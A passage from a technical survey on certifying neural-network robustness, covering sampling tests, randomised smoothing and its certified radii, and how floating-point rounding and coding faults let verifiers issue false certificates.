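| 0.05 | 98.4% | 42.7% | 12.4% |
| 0.10 | 97.0% | 22.7% | 4.8% |

The two figures for the rules count different things. At c = 0.05, about 800 of the 50,000 draws failed. Those failures could involve anywhere from about 40 points, if all 20 draws failed at each, to about 800 points, nearly a third of the total, if each failure fell on a different point. For a point whose 20 draws all passed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure probability is still 14 per cent.

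The true share of stable decisions at c = 0.05 therefore lies between 42.7 and 98.4 per cent. The gap may come partly from failures in corners of the box that 20 draws rarely reach, and partly from the certificate, which can count a rival rule as possible even when no single perturbation meets all of its conditions. The study used neither a directed attack nor an exact solver on the rules, so its results cannot separate these causes. For the ReLU network, it reports only certified figures.

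### When a probability is the right answer

Sampling only requires running the network, so it can be used when a company offers its model over the internet without releasing the weights that a certificate needs. It also works for any architecture, because there is no need to bound softmax, layer normalisation or an unusual activation function. Anderson and Sojoudi point out that the number of draws their method requires does not depend on the number or width of the layers. Linear bounds, by contrast, tend to become looser as a network gets deeper.

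The noise can have any distribution that the tester can simulate or record. An engineer can photograph the same scene a thousand times and use the actual variation between the images, or draw random rotations and changes in lighting. Norm balls describe such disturbances poorly. The result applies to later use only to the extent that the sampled conditions match the conditions of that use.

When no adversary chooses the disturbances, engineers often want to know the probability of failure. A worst-case requirement may be impossible to meet because of inputs that would never occur by chance. Marzari and colleagues note that a formal verifier rejects a whole region whether it contains a single adversarial point or a large area of failures. They also note that a certificate gives no information about perturbations beyond its radius. Sampling can show whether failures beyond that radius are common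 or rare.

Even for random noise, sampling may be impractical when the required failure probability is very low. An upper limit of 0.0003 allows 300 failures in a million uses. If a safety requirement permits one failure in a billion, the tester needs three billion draws without a failure for each input, or has to rely on an estimate such as multilevel splitting.

Some systems face both adversarial and random perturbations. For the 784-pixel example with a margin of 0.392, an engineer could certify every perturbation up to ε = 0.05 and use sampling to check that uniform noise up to about 0.78 changes the decision less than one time in a thousand. Between these two values, one step of the sign attack changes the decision, although random noise almost never does.

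## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that random samples around an input can give a worst-case certificate. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any base network. For each input, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network gives most often under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate.

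The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network, and the two can disagree. Suppose a base classifier with one input predicts the first class between −0.1 and 0.1 and the second class everywhere else. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of x = 0 falls in that interval only 31 per cent of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts the second class at 0.

### The certified radius

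Let p be the probability that the base network gives its most frequent class under the noise. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed decision is stable for every perturbation of ℓ2 size less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the example, p is 0.69, which gives a radius of 0.12.

The proof fixes a perturbation δ and looks for the worst base classifier that has this p at x, meaning the one that gives the chosen class least often around x + δ. This classifier can give other classes only on a set with probability 1 − p under the noise at x. The set does most damage where the shifted noise is most likely compared with the original noise. At a point y, the ratio of the two densities is

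exp((δ·(y − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of δ. The ratio depends only on how far y lies in the direction of δ, so the worst set is a half-space. Its flat boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input by δ brings it closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the chosen class keeps a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This exceeds 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

The half-space is a possible base classifier, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. For linear classifiers, the formula gives the same radius as the dual norm. With coefficients (3, −4), a margin of 0.6 and σ = 0.1, the noisy margin has standard deviation 0.5 and stays positive with probability Φ(1.2) = 0.885. The radius is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, as before.

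*Lipschitz Thinking* gives a shorter route to the radius. Whatever the base network is, Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. The difference between two classes therefore changes by at most 2/σ. If the top class has probability p and the runner-up has probability q, dividing the difference by this rate gives the general radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

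The radius certified by randomised smoothing, like that of a linear classifier, is a margin divided by its maximum rate of change. This maximum rate is known in advance because it depends only on the noise level σ, but the margin has no closed formula and has to be estimated by sampling.

### From samples to a certificate

Cohen and colleagues certify an input in four steps:

1. The program draws 100 noisy copies of the input, runs the base network on them and notes the most frequent class.
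2. It draws 100,000 new copies and counts how often the network gives that class. Reusing the first batch would bias the count upwards, because the program chose the class for doing well there.
3. From the count, it computes a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, the program reports the class and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise it abstains.

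The procedure replaces q with 1 − p, which is simple but can understate robustness. For example, if the top class has probability 0.45 and the runner-up 0.1, the general formula gives a radius of 0.58σ, but the procedure abstains.

When all n draws agree, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which is about 1 − 6.9/n for large n. The 3/N rule follows from the same argument, with 3 in place of 6.9 because it uses 95% confidence rather than 99.9%.

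| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Taking ten times as many draws raises the last radius by only 14 per cent. The procedure cannot report larger radii than these, even for a base network that gives the same class everywhere. If 99 per cent of 100,000 draws agree, the radius is 2.29σ, and knowing p exactly would raise it only to 2.33σ. More draws therefore help mainly when the vote is almost unanimous.

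On a 2018 graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each image from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours.

Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs fewer draws. With 100 draws per image, prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 draws, it abstained on 1 per cent. A perturbation inside the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's decision, but an adversary can use one to bring the vote so close to a tie that the program usually abstains.

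### Attempts to reduce the number of runs

Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the smoothed class probabilities from the undisturbed image in a single run. They compare its predictions with sampled lower bounds on separate calibration images to find an amount to subtract so that the predictions are rarely too high. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, and after about 100,000 images the surrogate had saved as much computation as its training required.

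This guarantee is weaker than the original because it holds only with a stated probability, for a random image from the same source as the calibration images. The surrogate may be consistently wrong on particular images, and an adversary who chooses the input can search for them.

In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy runs with a formula. They approximate most of the network by its gradient at the input, derive an approximate distribution of the class scores and sample from a substitute for that distribution. They report speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices and describe the guarantee as formal. But the confidence bound covers only the sampling from the substitute distribution. If the gradient poorly approximates the network's behaviour under large noise, the radius can be too large, as it can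 with CLEVER.

### Noise and accuracy

With σ = 0.5, the noise on a three-colour 224 × 224 ImageNet image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, far more than the perturbations the certificate covers. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy, the share of test images with a correct decision and a large enough certified radius, falls sharply when the base network is trained on clean images, which are nothing like these noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base network on noisy images.

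A larger σ allows larger certified radii, but the noise obscures more of the image. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier was correct on 67 per cent of ImageNet images and certified at radius 0.5 on 49 per cent, but no image could be certified at a radius above 0.95. With σ = 1, it was correct on 44 per cent and certified at radius 3 on 12 per cent.

Another remedy is to clean the image first. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of a ready-made classifier. The theorem holds for any base function, so it applies to the two networks together. The cleaned image can still differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that makes the cleaned image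 as misleading as possible and train the classifier on the resulting images.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel intensities from 0 to 1. Accuracy on unperturbed images is in brackets. At radius 1, an adversary could change 100 colour values by 0.1 each.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) |
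| *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed the best results to date for ℓ2, but they certified only 100 ImageNet images. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their 64 per cent result runs from about 54 to 73 per cent, which includes the 59 per cent they report for an earlier version of the method that trained the classifier on randomly chosen noise.

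The strongest deterministic results at this scale come from networks with a small known Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses weight matrices that preserve ℓ2 length, so the Lipschitz bound does not grow from layer to layer. Its two-billion-parameter network reaches 41.0 per cent accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images and 22.4 per cent certified accuracy at radius 1. Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy at this radius, but recent smoothing results also benefit from strong pretrained networks, so the gap does not reflect the certification method alone.

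The published CIFAR-10 results use different radii, but they can still be compared because certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 62.8 per cent of 500 images at radius 0.5, so their figure at 0.42 is at least as high. Hu and colleagues certify 55.8 per cent at 0.42, using extra generated training images. Their network classifies 92.7 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 75.2 per cent.

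Other comparisons between published figures are less informative. Tables of smoothing results often list the accuracy for the best σ at each radius, so one row can describe several classifiers. Many papers on linear relaxations report average radii, which cannot be converted into certified accuracies. Overall percentages also hide differences between classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce these differences by improving robustness for the worst class.

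### Smoothing beside dual-norm certificates

| | Dual-norm certificate | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier certified | The network itself | A vote of the network over noisy copies |
| Guarantee, with exact arithmetic | Certain | Correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9% per image |
| Norms | Any norm with a computable dual | ℓ2 with Gaussian noise; others by conversion or with different noise |
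| Access needed | All weights | Only the network's answers |
| Cost per input | Grows with depth and width, and steeply with branching | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
| Size of network | Small and medium networks, since bounds loosen with depth | ImageNet classifiers with hundreds of millions of parameters |
| Loss of accuracy | None from the certificate itself, but training for tight bounds can cause some | Noise lowers accuracy, more so for larger σ |

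An outsider can smooth a model offered over the internet, but the certified radii will usually be small unless the model was trained on noisy inputs or is paired with a good denoiser. The user must also deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the model many times for every prediction, whereas a network with a dual-norm certificate runs once.

Cohen and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2. Their strongest baseline, a later version of Wong and Kolter's dual method, also outperformed Fast-Lin and CROWN. Smoothing certified more images than this baseline at all but the smallest radii when both used the same small architecture, and at every radius when smoothing used a 110-layer base network. They attribute smoothing's advantage with the small architecture to the baseline's training for the dual bound, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights become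 zero. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both training and certification.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares smoothing with a Lipschitz bound on the same network, which assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph, so that only the certification method differs. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 draws to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound, and at that point it was about 2,000 times slower. The network had been designed for a tight Lipschitz bound, so smoothing would compare more favourably on an ordinary network.

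### Other norms in high dimension

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers the ℓ1 ball of radius R, but it covers the ℓ∞ ball only up to radius R/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates. An ImageNet image has d = 150,528, so √d is about 388. Covering a change of 8/255 in every coordinate would therefore require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy samples get the same label, σ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of pixel intensities.

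The same problem occurs on a smaller scale with handwritten digits. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 92 per cent of their digits at ℓ2 radius 1.25, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.045. Croce and colleagues combined the region penalty with adversarial training and reached a certified accuracy of 96.4 per cent at the larger ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

The conversion can understate the ℓ∞ radius because p contains no information about how the margin depends on individual pixels. The earlier linear margin of 0.392 has 784 coefficients of 0.01. A second margin of 0.392, with one coefficient of 0.28 and the rest zero, has the same ℓ2 radius of 1.4 and the same p for every σ, so smoothing gives both an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05. The dual norm gives the exact ℓ∞ radii, which are 0.05 for the first and 1.4 for the second.

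Changing the noise distribution does not remove the dependence on the input dimension d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius ε for every base classifier must have a variance of order dε² in 99 per cent of the pixels. The required variance also depends on the gap between the top two class scores. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d, even for ℓ∞.

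*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) adds that methods using only p cannot certify ℓ1 or ℓ2 radii that grow with d while keeping useful accuracy. The proof covers two classes, and the paper leaves open whether an equally strong limit holds for more than two.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a larger version of an image remains recognisable under stronger noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat the same content and the noise averages out. If σ can double whenever the width and height double, the ℓ∞ radius R/√d does not shrink. In practice, however, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* that certified ℓ2 radii are similar across data sets with very different image sizes, so the ℓ∞ radii shrink as images get larger.

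### Adding information to the vote

These limits apply to methods that use only p, so a certificate may improve by using other facts about the base network. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) use known symmetries in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. If shifting a whole three-dimensional scan doesn't change the classifier's output, the program can subtract the average shift from a perturbation before measuring its size. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an ℓ2 radius for the full image.

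Double sampling, or DSRS, uses a second noise distribution. Li and colleagues estimate p under the first distribution, then estimate the probability of the same class under noise confined to a ball around the input. If p is 0.6, the worst-case half-space begins 0.25σ from the input and fills about 40 per cent of the second distribution. If all draws from the ball give the chosen class, this half-space can realistically be ruled out. DSRS then computes the largest radius that holds for every base classifier consistent with both estimates.

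Li and colleagues prove that the ℓ2 radius can be at least 0.02σ√d, so the ℓ∞ radius is at least 0.02σ for any image size. The ℓ2 bound is 7.8σ for ImageNet, twice the radius that ordinary smoothing certifies from 100,000 unanimous draws, but only 1.1σ for CIFAR-10. The theorem requires a sufficiently large d and a noise distribution that puts more probability near the input than a Gaussian does.

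It also assumes that the base network makes essentially no errors in a ball that holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. In high dimension, the radius of this ball is about σ√d, fifty times the radius that the theorem guarantees. The assumption is even stronger for a ReLU network, because its scores are continuous and so any strict error is surrounded by a small region of errors. If errors have zero probability, there are no strict errors, and the base network is itself correct throughout the larger ball.

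Sampling cannot confirm this assumption, because draws without errors only put an upper bound on the error rate. Li and colleagues found that it may hold for a significant portion of ImageNet inputs, and they simulate the case where a few errors remain. Their program gives a valid radius without the assumption because it uses the sampled bounds on both probabilities. With 100,000 draws, it certified consistently larger radii than ordinary smoothing on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

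## Errors in the programs that issue certificates

The proofs behind certificates treat a network as a function of real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the deployed network is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The program that issues the certificate also rounds, and its code may contain bugs. Researchers have found false certificates from all three causes.

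### How rounding can reverse a verdict

Networks often run in single precision, a format with 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, which the computer rounds to 16,777,216. The value of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

If adding a final term of −0.5 gives the margin, the margin is −0.5 in the first order and 0.5 in the second, so the order of addition determines the decision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity consider this dependence on order the main obstacle to verifying deployed networks (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025). Parallel processors may add terms in a different order on each run, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input.

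Rounding can also give the last step of a dual-norm certificate the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 1, each of ten coefficients is 1, and ε is 0.1 in ℓ∞. Double precision stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number, and with that value the exact lower bound 1 − 10ε is about −5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. But a program that adds ε ten times gets 0.9999999999999999, computes a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, and certifies a decision that a permitted perturbation overturns.

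### Adversarial inputs for verified networks

Such errors matter only if the lowest margin in the ball is close to zero, but an adversary can look for inputs where it is. Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such inputs in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and chose 32 certified images for each. They dimmed each image until the verifier only just certified it, then searched the permitted perturbations for one that changed the deployed network's decision.

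The result depended on the software that ran the network. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing convolutions, all from one library, and found adversarial inputs in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

CROWN was not fooled in this test because its bounds were too loose to certify any of the dimmed digit images, although it certified 29 of the 32 originals. Jia and Rinard then built a network that fooled CROWN too, in which it could prove every hidden unit stable. A verifier usually multiplies the weight matrices of always-on layers together beforehand, while the deployed network applies them one at a time. The two calculations agree in real arithmetic but round differently, and the certified margin was only 10⁻⁷. All five implementations had adversarial inputs inside the certified ball.

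Jia and Rinard argue that proving stability at ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not solve the problem, because the error may exceed the difference between the two values, and whoever supplies the network can enlarge the error.

The solver inside a complete verifier is another source of error. Szász and colleagues describe an attack by Zombori and colleagues (2021) that exploits numerical errors in a mixed-integer solver. Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the verifier certified the attacked networks as robust even though they contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

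### Soundness for the deployed network

Outward rounding is an established way to protect a verifier's own calculations from rounding errors. The program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example with ten coefficients, rounding each partial sum up gives a total above 1, so the computed lower bound is negative and the program correctly does not issue the certificate.

Outward rounding keeps the bound valid for the network in real arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed network. For the sum 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 in single precision, a verifier that works from left to right gets the range from 1 to 1, because every step is exact. That range contains the true value, but a deployed network that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0. If the verifier also adds the 1 before subtracting, its range runs from 0 to 2 and contains both 0 and 1.

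Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Interval arithmetic can enclose the deployed sums if the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest results are known, but they argue that practical soundness requires much more computation.

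Researchers tested existing verifiers on networks they had built to depend on the order or precision of the arithmetic. Such a network can behave normally on one machine and misclassify most inputs on another. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the real-number network rather than the deployed one.

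### Rounding in randomised smoothing

The theorem behind randomised smoothing assumes that the noise can take any real value, but a computer generates noise in small steps. Suppose the steps are 0.01 and σ is 0.25. Noisy copies of the input 0 are then always multiples of 0.01, and noisy copies of 0.005 never are. If a base classifier gives the first class on multiples of 0.01 and the second class everywhere else, 100,000 noisy copies of 0 all get the first class. The formula certifies a radius of 0.95, but the smoothed decision changes at a distance of 0.005.

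With true Gaussian noise, an exact multiple of 0.01 would have probability zero. Actual number formats have much finer steps, so a trained network is unlikely to behave like this by accident, but the theorem does not exclude it.

Murray cites Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), who showed that rounding can also make a computed certified radius larger than the exact one. They found adversarial examples at distances between the two radii.

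### Faults in a Lipschitz certifier

Some false certificates come from the choice of algorithm or from coding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino and colleagues published in 2021. The certifier multiplies the operator norms of the layers to get a Lipschitz constant, so it is sound only if it never underestimates a norm.

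The program computed the norms by power iteration. This method starts from a vector v, repeatedly replaces it with MᵀMv, where M is the weight matrix, and returns the length of Mv divided by the length of v. This ratio never exceeds the operator norm, so power iteration may underestimate the norm if it stops too early.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the operator norm. After the last step, the method takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm. It then takes one square root for each step. The table shows both methods on a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its true norm is 2. Power iteration starts from (1, 1).

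| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

With a margin of 1, the estimate of 1.58 would certify a radius of 0.63, but the true norm supports a radius of only 0.5. If power iteration started from (0, 1), its estimate would be 1 at every iteration.

Tobler and colleagues also found three faults in the implementation:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before dividing by it. In layers with small weights, this addition could exceed the length itself and make the estimated norm far too small.
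- If all class scores were equal, the program certified the decision at every radius. The correct radius for a tie is zero.
- For networks with extremely small weights, rounding turned the Lipschitz constant into zero, which again certified every decision at every radius.

To show how serious the first fault was, Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. The program then reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. They consider the program adequate for training robust networks but not for certifying their decisions.

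### A formally verified certifier

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets a mathematical specification. The program uses Gram iteration, calculates with exact fractions and never underestimates a square root. The Dafny proof covers the code itself, so it rules out all three faults.

On a digit classifier with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74 per cent of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76 per cent for the earlier program. Attacks showed that at most another 1.72 per cent of the images could be robust. The verified program therefore lost few certificates on this network, but computing the Lipschitz constants with exact fractions was slow, taking 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After that, each certificate took about eight milliseconds.

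The guarantee still relies on Dafny's tools and on several linear algebra facts that the proof takes as axioms. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its specification assumes that the network computes with real numbers.

Murray, one of its developers, tested whether this last assumption matters. A global Lipschitz constant usually overestimates how fast the margin can fall, but this slack did not always absorb the rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers in single precision, he found 30 certified inputs with a nearby input that the deployed network classified differently. But the certified radii in these cases were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the ordinary test images found no false certificates.

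The result changed when Murray added a large constant in one layer of each network and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this hardly affects the output, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In single precision, the large intermediate values increased the rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but at the usual radii the search now refuted 24 certificates for digits, 204 for clothing and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent of the certified images). The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

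### Allowing for the network's own rounding

A deployed network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. Murray therefore keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-number network and adds two limits on rounding error. Let E₀ limit the error in the margin at the original input, and let E₁ limit it anywhere in the ball. If m is the margin that the deployed network computes, the decision is stable when

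m > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

The exact margin at the input is at least m − E₀. Moving within the ball lowers it by at most Lε, and rounding at the new input lowers the computed margin by at most another E₁.

To find these limits, the program uses a standard result on sums of products. If the absolute values of n products add up to S, rounding changes the sum of the products by at most about ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)S, whatever the order of addition, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the four-term margin of 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5, the limit is about 8, more than the true value of 0.5, so the program would not issue a certificate. The program carries the limits from layer to layer and also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

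Engineers who can test the network before deployment can tighten the limits by also running it in double precision and measuring the difference. The table gives the percentage of test images that are correctly classified and certified. The last two columns are for DeepPoly, with and without an allowance for single-precision rounding.

| Data set | Lipschitz, no rounding | Lipschitz, worst-case limits | Lipschitz, measured limits | DeepPoly, no rounding | DeepPoly, with rounding |
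|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |

The Lipschitz method loses few certificates when it allows for rounding errors, except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes this to the size of the inputs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, and CIFAR-10 images are very large relative to the certified radius. The 62-class network has the same hidden layers but smaller inputs, and it loses far fewer certificates.

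DeepPoly loses more because it allows for rounding in every product, and these allowances build up through the width and depth of the network. Its losses are larger than the table shows, because this version does not count all single-precision errors. DeepPoly certified almost nothing on four of the five networks with the public program's own single-precision setting. However, all five had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. Neither method lost any certificates to rounding in double precision, and neither certified anything in half precision.

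Murray's program rejected every false certificate from his searches. On the altered networks it certified nothing at the usual radii. It also computes the norms in double precision with a proven limit on the error, which cut the preparation time for CIFAR-10 from many hours to about 20 seconds. Each certificate takes at most 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, given some axioms about matrix norms, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Murray used generative AI to help develop both the proofs and the program. Rocq checks the proofs no matter who wrote them, but confidence in the program depends on Murray's audit and on comparisons with the verified certifier's results. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which processors may not follow if they combine several operations into one or use special routines.

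Most leading verifiers make no allowance for rounding error. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou assume that both the network and their own calculations use real arithmetic. PyRAT uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which protects its own calculations from rounding error.

Another solution is to change the network so that rounding errors no longer matter. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the weights and the outputs of units to multiples of fixed steps. If the gap between possible values of a sum is more than twice the largest rounding error, the computer can recover the exact value by rounding to the nearest possible one. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function, but in 2020 there was little research on training such networks to be robust.

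### Proofs that a small program can check

Checking a proof can be simple even if the solver needed a long and complicated search to find it. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a method in which the solver supplies a list of multipliers as exact fractions. A small program then multiplies each known inequality by its multiplier, adds the resulting inequalities, and compares the sum with the claimed bound.

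For the example network at ε = 0.75, let r be the second unit's output. The first unit is always on, so the margin is x₁ + x₂ − r. Three inequalities are enough:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 5/4 | 1/6 |
| x₂ ≥ 1/4 | 11/6 |
| (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 1/2) − r ≥ 0 | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives x₁ + x₂ + 5/12 − r ≥ 2/3, so the margin is at least 1/4, which is the bound from the linear relaxation. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers, because adding valid inequalities with non-negative multipliers always gives another valid inequality. A rounding error in the solver can make the check fail but cannot produce a false bound.

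The same idea covers the parts of a branch-and-bound search that no permitted perturbation reaches. For each part, the solver supplies multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, such as 0 ≥ 1. If the problem has d variables, it needs at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, which keeps the proof short.

The checker must still start from inequalities that describe the network correctly. The third inequality in the table holds only if z₂ stays between −0.5 and 2.5, so that range also needs a proof. The result applies to the network computed in real-number arithmetic. Jia and Rinard point out that an exact proof matches the deployed network only if that network also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.

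### Automatic checks of a certifier's design

A faulty rule for bounding a unit would affect every network that a certifier analyses. Researchers usually prove such rules correct by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automate these proofs with a procedure called ProveSound.

The designer writes the certifier's rules in a small language made for this purpose. The rules for DeepPoly take about 20 lines. For each operation in a network, ProveSound tries to prove that if the inputs lie within their stated bounds, the outputs do too. The proof has to hold for networks of any depth and with any connections, so ProveSound uses a single symbolic piece of network to represent every piece to which a rule could apply. It passes the resulting formula to a general-purpose logic solver.

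Such a check can catch errors like choosing the wrong line for an unstable ReLU. Singh and colleagues prove that ProveSound accepts only sound rules, provided the logic solver is correct.

ProveSound does not check the program that carries out the rules. Singh and colleagues separate the rules from the program because existing certifier libraries are large and difficult to verify. A library can still implement a correct rule incorrectly, as Leino and colleagues' program did when it added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector.
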